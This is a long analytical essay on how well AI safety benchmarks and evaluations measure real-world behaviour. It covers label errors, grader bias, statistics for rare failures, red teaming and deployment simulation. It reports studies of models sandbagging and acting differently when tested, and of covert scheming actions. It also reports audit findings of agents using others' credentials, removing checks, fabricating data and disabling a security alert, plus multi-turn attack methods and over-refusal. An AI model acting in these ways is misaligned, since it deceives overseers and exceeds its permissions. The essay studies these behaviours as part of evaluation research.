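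FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the full correction addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the set. According to a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores then rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same.

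If that account is right, it supports a common defence of today's benchmarks, that they are flawed but "kind of work", which Wallach and colleagues list among the objections they hear. An error that lowers every model's score by the same few points has little effect on a ranking. A ranking may be enough for customers choosing between two models, but risk management needs accurate scores, because a safety framework compares a model with a fixed level of capability. A test that wrongly rejects correct answers could make a model appear to be below a danger threshold that it has already crossed. OpenAI says that coding results inform its decisions about safety and release.

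### Has anyone audited a safety benchmark as closely?

Experts examined the disputed questions in these three tests one by one, and the organisation responsible for each test then corrected or abandoned it. No published audit of a safety benchmark appears to match this work, though several do in part.

The broadest study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share in any field, compared with 14.1% for coding and 13.2% for mathematics. If these figures are right, faulty tasks are about three times as common in safety benchmarks as in coding benchmarks, which have received much more scrutiny. But some of the faults may be matters of opinion, because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, while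 a mathematics problem usually has one numerical answer.

A review of disputed labels supports this suspicion. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examines, one by one, 311 labels from benchmarks for AI alignment failures, all cases where an automated detector called Jev had disagreed with the label. The most common explanation for the disagreement was a questionable interpretation on nine of the 21 benchmarks, a dispute about the boundary of the concept on six, an error by Jev on four, and a clear labelling error on only two.

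One of those benchmarks was meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken, but its labels recorded only whether the model's answer was correct. A small model got 44 of 50 questions wrong even when the user had expressed no opinion, so most of the errors the benchmark counted as sycophancy happened because the model didn't know the answer.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of the labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two datasets of harmful and toxic conversations. Three human auditors changed over 14% of the labels they reviewed in each dataset, and each change required unanimous agreement. These figures probably overstate the error rate for the datasets as a whole, because the auditors focused on labels that the researchers' own system had flagged as wrong, and they read its reasoning before deciding.

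*ATBench* (2026) has the most complete human check. The benchmark contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Five reviewers read every record before release and changed only five labels. That is encouraging, but all five reviewers were graduate students on the team that built the benchmark, and they shared its definition of "unsafe". Outsiders who questioned that definition might have changed many more labels.

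### The same model with a different score

Even a valid question can give unstable results. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave examples when it called for a "science of evals". Changing the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. In an extreme case, small formatting changes shifted the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 points.

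Those examples come from models of 2023 and earlier. One commenter on the post argued that a moderate amount of extra training on similar questions would remove much of the problem. This is a good answer for tests of capability but not for tests of propensity, because the extra training could change the behaviour the tester wants to observe. Parents will also phrase a dosing question in many different ways, and an evaluator needs to know whether any of them produce dangerous answers. It therefore makes sense to try many wordings in a safety test and report the worst result along with the average.

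The set-up of a test still affects the results for newer models. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from Stanford's HELM project, using the three models and 14 benchmarks shared by both. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. They attribute the difference to formatting, since HELM included worked examples in its prompts and they did not. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who saw only one project's score would have no reason to suspect that the other's was so different.

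### When an AI marks the answers

Checking thousands of free-form answers by hand is expensive, so many evaluators use a language model instead. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used such a grader at least in part. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that these graders can favour answers from their own model family, and that the order of two answers can affect which one they choose.

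An AI grader can influence a benchmark's rankings more than the concept being tested does. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks and found that sharing an AI grader predicted similar rankings far better than sharing a concept did. After they accounted for the grader, a shared concept no longer predicted similarity at all. Some of this may be due to the free-form answers that AI graders usually mark, rather than the graders themselves.

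Graders cause particular trouble when the harm is rare. Suppose the medical chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which ten are dangerous. A grader catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 safe answers, which is about 20. It reports

9 + 20 = 29 dangerous answers,

nearly three times the true number, even though it was right about 98% of the time. A new version of the chatbot with only five dangerous answers would score about 24 or 25, so halving the danger would look like a small improvement.

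The evaluator can correct for this by having doctors check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers to estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. The evaluator has to repeat the correction for each new model, because the grader's error rates may vary with the chatbot's style.

### Error bars

A test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, or 90%. If the questions are a random sample of the kind that matters, the standard error is

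√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from roughly 86% to 94%. If the tester drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate.

Suppose a second model scores 94% on a separate sample of 200 questions, four points above the first model's 90%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 points, so the two models may be equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference, the tester would need roughly 720 questions for each model.

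Giving both models the same questions can help show whether a lead is due to chance. If the rival correctly answered all 180 questions that the first model did, plus eight more, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because if two equally good models differed on eight questions, all eight would favour the same model only once in 128 tries. If the rival gained 20 questions and lost 12, it would still lead by four points, but that would be very little evidence that it was better. Readers can't tell which of these happened from two published percentages.

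Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Adding them takes little effort and would prevent many unsupported claims of progress. But they account only for sampling error, so they do not detect faulty questions or a biased grader.

### Do the proposed repairs work?

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations: define what the test should measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the test's validity. The advice is sensible, but they based it on a review of existing practice and did not test whether benchmarks that follow it predict anything better.

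The four-level framework has a similar gap. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier and shorter version of their argument, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) stress that the framework is no panacea and will often reveal how far a test falls short of what its designers hoped.

In at least one case, a clearer concept led to better measurement. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, so a model that refuses nearly everything can do well on them. Researchers introduced "over-refusal" benchmarks to detect this excessive caution. Desai and colleagues found that models with high refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, as the designers intended. One of these benchmarks, OR-Bench, also agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Unlike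 the bias benchmarks, then, benchmarks with different names here measure different things.

Expert review before release helps less than one might expect. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix an older benchmark. Three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems from the older benchmark to select the 500 that looked sound, but OpenAI later found faults in at least 82 of those. The replacement OpenAI suggested had a similar problem. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new problems specifically for testing, since the existing ones came from the working records of software projects. But experts wrote the FrontierMath problems from scratch and vetted them, and 42% still needed correction.

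Statistical screening has better evidence behind it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key may be wrong. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The method can also expose possible contamination, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key may have been trained on the key. However, it will miss an error in the key if every model shares the mistaken belief that led to it.

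For safety labels, testers can also compare pairs of inputs that differ in a single detail. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks that combine text and images. If a request is safe with one image but dangerous with another that differs in one detail, a model cannot score well on both by reacting to an alarming word. Such pairs remove only some of the shortcuts a model can use.

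AI systems are making detailed audits much cheaper. In OpenAI's check of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers agreed in 74% of cases with the categories the AI pipeline had assigned, and they were more likely than the pipeline to label a task broken. The reviewers and the pipeline examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the check provides little evidence about faults the filter missed.

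Audits can go wrong as well. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five kinds of failure found during an audit of five safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and BBQ. The failures were in the auditing software and could not be seen in the final numbers. This small case study of two models and 200 items does not show how common such failures are, but it gives auditors good reason to publish their code and item-level verdicts so that others can check them.

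## What does a clean test result show about behaviour after release?

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer has dealt with all these problems. Doctors wrote the questions, other doctors checked the answer key, and repeated runs give the same result. The developer runs the test and finds no dangerous answers. How reassuring this is depends on how many questions the test has, how closely they resemble what parents send, and whether the chatbot behaves the same way outside the test.

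### No failures in 3,000 trials

If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean answers, the upper limit is

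3/3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one test in 20 of this size would come out clean. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero, and this test cannot show which. Suppose parents have 1.2 million dosing conversations with the chatbot every week (an invented figure). The clean result is then compatible with anything from no dangerous answers to

1,200,000 × 0.001 = 1,200 a week.

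Real trials are often much smaller. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes Mo, a medical chatbot supervised by general practitioners who reviewed each message within 15 minutes. They judged none of 298 completed conversations potentially dangerous overall, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such conversations at about 1%. However, they flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies, and counting it as a failure raises the limit to about 1.6%.

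*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to public safety benchmarks. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 times would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A test would need almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 times, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Existing benchmarks can therefore give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Kaur had to assume the failure rates in these calculations because developers have published few real ones.

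The formula also requires independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Suppose the 3,000 dosing questions come in groups of ten similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

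which leaves the equivalent of about 1,580 independent questions. The upper limit nearly doubles, to about 0.19%, or almost 2,300 dangerous answers a week. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

Published results often omit the information needed for such a correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

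### Do the test messages resemble real ones?

Even if the test questions are independent, the 0.1% limit applies only to messages like those in the test. Suppose every test question states the child's weight, but 40% of real parents leave it out. The test then provides no information about 480,000 of the 1.2 million weekly conversations. If the chatbot guesses the weight in those conversations and gives a dangerous dose in 1% of them, it gives 4,800 dangerous answers a week, four times the 1,200 implied by the 0.1% limit.

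Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking test messages to real ones, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two automatic measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

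Tests of medical AI have a similar weakness, because they usually present cases written in advance, with the relevant facts already selected. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between such cases and what a worried person types. It cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health under-rated more than half of the emergencies, recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to an emergency department. When family or friends had played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were about twelve times higher (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and the changes were mostly towards less urgent care. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect.

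*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) asks benchmark makers to state what has to be true for a score to carry over to a clinic. A licensing exam, for instance, assumes that all the information is available at the start. Some assumptions, such as that a higher score leads to better health, can't be checked with benchmark data. In one deployment the paper describes, AI help did not make health workers better at deciding which patients needed tests.

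### The warmth study and 300,000 medical interactions

Bengio and colleagues use two studies to illustrate the evaluation gap. One is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Before and after training, they tested each model on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

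The paper's summary reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, the range that Bengio and colleagues repeat. The averages in its detailed results are mostly lower. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher overall and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. These increases are still large, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

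The same models did about as well as before on two standard benchmarks, one for broad knowledge and one for mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who saw only these three results would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to sound cold, and the cold versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which makes it unlikely that the retraining itself caused the problem.

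Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors before any deployment by adding a few sentences, such as an expression of sadness, to existing test questions. Bengio and colleagues conclude from the study that some harms surface only during deployment, but it is better evidence that developers can choose the wrong tests than that no test would have worked. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted wrong answers, not people who came to harm.

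The other study concerns real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. They do not say how many responses were unsafe. A failure rate of 0.1%, which 3,000 clean trials cannot rule out, would produce about 300 unsafe responses among 300,000 interactions. Some failures would therefore be unsurprising even if the earlier tests were valid, but thousands would suggest that the tests had missed something important.

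### What a failed attack shows

The calculations so far assume that failures occur at random, but people who misuse a chatbot do not send it random requests. If each new wording has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Red teams therefore search for failures as an attacker would.

If a red team finds a failure and can reproduce it, the system can produce that output. If the red team finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how good the team was. Kaur proposes comparing how often the same red team would succeed against an unsafe model and how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%. The team is then nine times as likely to find nothing if the model is acceptable (90%) as if it is unsafe (10%), so one clean campaign shifts the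 odds ninefold towards "acceptable". With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds ninefold towards a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

If a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, a campaign with no successful attacks provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested. This could happen if the red team counts any mention of a poison's name as a success, since acceptable models also name poisons. Developers often report only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, and a reader can't tell from that number whether the red team can distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

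Counting the attempts can also mislead. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. An independent repetition would require someone else to start again from the beginning.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements of safety. It notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. It also cites researchers who studied a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEFCON hacker conference and concluded that red teaming cannot effectively assess harms that arise when people use AI in social settings. For example, someone who spends an afternoon attacking a chatbot will not find out whether a lonely user comes to depend on it over a year.

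A clean test result can be strong evidence about common failures, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones. Kaur's formula implies that 520 clean answers shift the odds about 14-fold towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. If both rates are a tenth as high, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A developer also needs more evidence when releasing an unsafe model would do more harm. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially considers both failure rates equally likely, Kaur calculates that it should ask for 915 clean trials to distinguish a 1% rate from half that rate, and about 92,000 when the higher rate is 0.01%.

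Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly include at most 100,000 trials. A benchmark of that size could not give the evidence a regulator would want about failures much rarer than one in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers acknowledge this limit and rely on other kinds of evidence for such failures. Models might help with biological weapons this rarely, but nobody has measured how often they do.

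### Weak set-ups

Weak elicitation can also produce a clean result in a capability test. If an agent completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who gives it ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success.

Kaur recommends checking AI tests with a positive control, much as a chemist would check a poison test on a sample known to contain poison. The tester applies the procedure to a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counts how often the procedure brings it out. A clean result on a new model is useful evidence that it lacks the capability if the procedure succeeds nine times in ten on the reference model, but very weak evidence if it succeeds once in ten. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success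 rate. Across nine public disclosures from frontier developers, only one result included both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials.

### Models that notice the test

Kaur's positive control works only if the new model doesn't hide behaviour that the reference model shows. Evaluation awareness makes that doubtful, because a model may recognise a test from an implausible company name, made-up data or an obstacle that looks deliberately placed, and then behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. They also report that models now more commonly tell tests from real use.

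Apparent improvements are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training may have made the models more honest, but it may also have made them better at recognising when they were being tested, which OpenAI acknowledges could have affected the results.

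Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden goal, because a model that conceals the goal throughout the test produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They accept that such tests can show that a capability is present and can put useful bounds on bias.

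Clean test results cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal. But unless a model with such a goal would conceal it perfectly, a long series of clean results makes the goal less likely.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to also examine the model's internal workings. In one study they cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The study's evaluators had access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. If deception were rare, most of the flags would still be false, as with the AI grader that flagged safe dosing answers. Seth and Sankarapu consider the study of models' internals too immature to be enough on its own.

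### How likely is it that a misaligned model passes?

In July 2026 Alexa Pan asked how often an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a clean result is weaker evidence of alignment if the assessment often misses misaligned models.

Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 50, or 5%, are misaligned. The assessment never raises a false alarm, so all 950 sound models pass. If it catches half of the misaligned ones, the other 25 pass too, and the share of misaligned models among those that pass is

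25/(950 + 25) = 2.6%.

If it catches 90%, only five get through, and the share falls to

5/(950 + 5) = 0.5%.

An assessment that catches no misaligned models would leave the probability of misalignment at 5%, however thorough it looked. The result also depends on the starting figure, and nobody knows what that should be. If half of all new models were misaligned, an assessment that caught 90% of them would still leave a 9% chance that a model that passed was misaligned.

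Real assessments do raise false alarms. If this one also flagged 10% of the sound models, a clean result would mean almost the same as before, leaving a 0.6% probability that the model is misaligned. But about two-thirds of the alarms would be false, because the assessment would flag 95 sound models and 45 misaligned ones.

Adding a second assessment helps only if it catches misaligned models that the first one misses. If each catches half of the misaligned models and their misses are independent, 12 or 13 get through both, and the probability that a model that passes is misaligned drops from 2.6% to 1.3%. But if both assessments miss the same 25 models because those models recognise a test, the probability stays at 2.6%.

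Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking a team that doesn't know the goal to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than a team without access to the data. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops during training. Kaur adds that if the real model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test, a detection rate measured on the reference model will be too high.

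### Do better scores still go with better behaviour?

Evaluation awareness can make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which means working out what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. It suggests that a model's idea of what the test is for may explain part of the difference. For example, a model might treat a warning in a test as part of a puzzle and try to get around it, but obey a similar warning in a real company's system.

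The same study found that models with better evaluation scores still tended to behave better in production. The scores were therefore useful for ranking models, even though they gave the wrong failure rate. The evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, and the link between scores and production behaviour could weaken as models become better at recognising when they are being tested.

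David Manheim defends testing on more general grounds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. He considers it a mistake either to trust evaluations or to ignore them. He agrees that scores are hard to interpret, that contamination makes models difficult to compare, and that companies publish too little about what they tested. But he argues that policymakers who ignore the results will fall back on impressions, and that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to readers who understand what the evaluators measured.

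The Bayes example supports Manheim up to a point, because even an assessment that catches only half of misaligned models roughly halves the probability of misalignment after a clean result. However, a poor test can do more damage than no test if people overestimate it. A developer with no results might release the chatbot to a few hundred families first, but might release it to everyone after seeing 3,000 clean answers to unrealistic questions. Manheim's argument therefore depends on his condition that readers understand the test, and he describes current reporting as "a mess".

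### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's December post describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests check, for example, whether an agent gets around explicit prohibitions, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. They are good for checking whether a known problem has returned in a new model. But newer models may detect that a test environment is artificial even if earlier models did not, so OpenAI has to keep making the environments more realistic.

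OpenAI has also developed a method between testing and observation, called deployment simulation. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's response, and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then checks the replacements for undesired behaviour and estimates how often it will occur after release. For coding agents, OpenAI also simulates the use of tools.

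The medical chatbot's developer could do the same with last month's dosing questions, including those from parents who left out the child's weight. This would remove the most obvious difference between tests and use. Real messages should also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. After release, the developer can repeat the measurement on real conversations to check whether its forecast was right.

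TokenFeed's brief article *openai taught ai to fail in private before it fails in public* reports that OpenAI tried the method on four models from its GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time and revealed misbehaviour that standard tests had missed. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalised its predictions before it looked at the real data and could not adjust them afterwards, which is a much stronger check than most benchmarks receive. But predicting whether an error will become more or less common is easier than predicting how common it will be, and random guessing would get the direction right about half the time.

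The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1.2 million messages a week, a failure just below that threshold could happen about six times a week. That rate might be acceptable for clumsy answers about cough syrup, but not for usable weapon instructions. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 600,000 clean messages to rule out a rate of one in 200,000.

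The conversations also come from people who were talking to an older model. If the new chatbot is more persuasive, parents may ask it different questions or stop checking its answers, and inserting its reply into an old conversation cannot show how they would have responded. The conversations will also lack any kinds of use that people first tried after OpenAI collected the messages.

### AI auditors and failures in use

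OpenAI's third approach, adversarial auditing, is meant to find problems that ordinary use and fixed tests rarely reveal. An AI agent acts as a red team, trying one situation after another to make the model misbehave. A Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, lists some of the results. Models used someone else's login details to complete a task, removed checks that were holding up their work, and made up substitute data without telling the user.

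These findings show that the failures are possible, but not how often they occur in real use. The auditor looks for unusual situations, so its success rate has no simple relation to the failure rate among ordinary users. As with red-teaming, a clean audit doesn't rule out failures, since a better auditor might have found some. An auditor may discover a severe failure that is too rare to measure with deployment simulation, but the developer still won't have a good estimate of how often it will occur.

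Observing AI systems during real work avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, and it reveals mistakes that a test writer would be unlikely to imagine. HeadTopics describes an agent inside OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent also applied the instruction to monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert.

OpenAI had a more serious surprise with a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, and short tests cannot reproduce this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead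 of single steps before restoring limited access.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that improvement on the tests it had built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that a test can predict behaviour in use when its tasks resemble real ones in content and length. But OpenAI added other safeguards at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement in production came from training against the new tests. The only evidence for that improvement is also OpenAI's own account. That may change, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, whose agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, has agreed to let outside evaluators examine what its alignment tests miss.

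## Which harms do current evaluations miss?

Evaluations usually detect only the kinds of harm that someone decided to look for. Deployment simulation, for example, examines the medical chatbot's answers, so it can't show whether parents are losing the habit of reading the label.

### What reviewers have counted

Citing an early review by Rauh and colleagues, Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered its wider context. At least 84% therefore considered neither. Later reviews counted other things, so they can't show how much these percentages have changed, but they do show where large gaps remain.

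*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

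This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on each subject, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a bad test can score well.

Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, the average score fell to 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025. It recovered to 0.66 in the third quarter, mostly because of better reporting on bias and sensitive content, while the score for environmental costs fell further, to 0.18. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the recovery may just reflect which companies released one.

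Interviews with ten people at model developers suggest some reasons for these gaps. One said that companies don't report their environmental impact because it has become "a touchy subject" and they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The sample is small, but these explanations fit the decline in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown that they could measure that impact.

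Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as misplaced trust and growing inequality, because these depend on how an organisation uses the model. The seven subjects they included are therefore the ones a developer can most easily assess before release.

Safety benchmarks are also narrow. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new variants of known problems. Five cover well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety testers rarely consider, such as harms that fall unevenly on vulnerable people. Only two test for unforeseen behaviour.

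### Why refusal rates mislead

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends safety tests that do more than count refusals. It defines the goal as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

Refusing to answer can be dangerous. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that rewards refusals, but a person in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". If a parent asks about a toddler who has just swallowed half a bottle of paracetamol, a chatbot that declines to discuss overdoses could delay the trip to hospital.

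Refusal rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model answers by the share of all messages that contain such a request. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of two kinds of harmful request, one of which appears in one message in 10,000 and the other in one in 100 (invented figures). The chatbot then gives

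0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 harmful answers per million messages

of the first kind, and 500 per million of the second. The refusal rates are identical, but users receive a hundred times as many harmful answers of the second kind.

The first kind could still be the greater risk if each answer did far more damage. Most benchmarks don't help with that comparison. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

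### Longer conversations

A test that sends one message and grades one reply will miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people, even though each question might look harmless alone.

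Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to what the tested model just said. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This rule is strict, and the results depend heavily on length. If a chatbot gives an inappropriate reply 1% of the time, independently of earlier replies, it fails 1% of one-message tests but

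1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of conversations with 20 replies. Two developers can therefore compare failure rates only if their test conversations are about equally long.

Persistent users may also succeed more often than this calculation implies, because they adapt. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, broke harmful goals into a series of innocent-looking requests and tried them on AI agents in 176 scenarios. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that, for some models, agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as in single-request tests.

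These examples all involve somebody with bad intentions. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) had already pointed out that tests over several turns were scarce and that most assumed a malicious user. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening isn't attacking it, and a grader may not mark any single reply as inappropriate. Every one of those conversations would pass under Anthropic's rule, even if the person had stopped seeing friends by the end of the year.

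### Harms that take months

Emotional dependence and loss of skill are changes in a person, so a researcher has to observe the person more than once. To find out whether parents get worse at reading medicine labels, the medical chatbot's developer could recruit 1,000 new parents, give half of them the chatbot for a year, and then ask everyone to work out a dose without help.

Many parents in the comparison group would probably use another company's chatbot during that year. Surveying existing users would be cheaper, but parents who are already unsure about doses may use the chatbot more. A link between heavy use and poor skills would therefore not show which caused the other. Surveys of loneliness among users of companion apps have the same problem.

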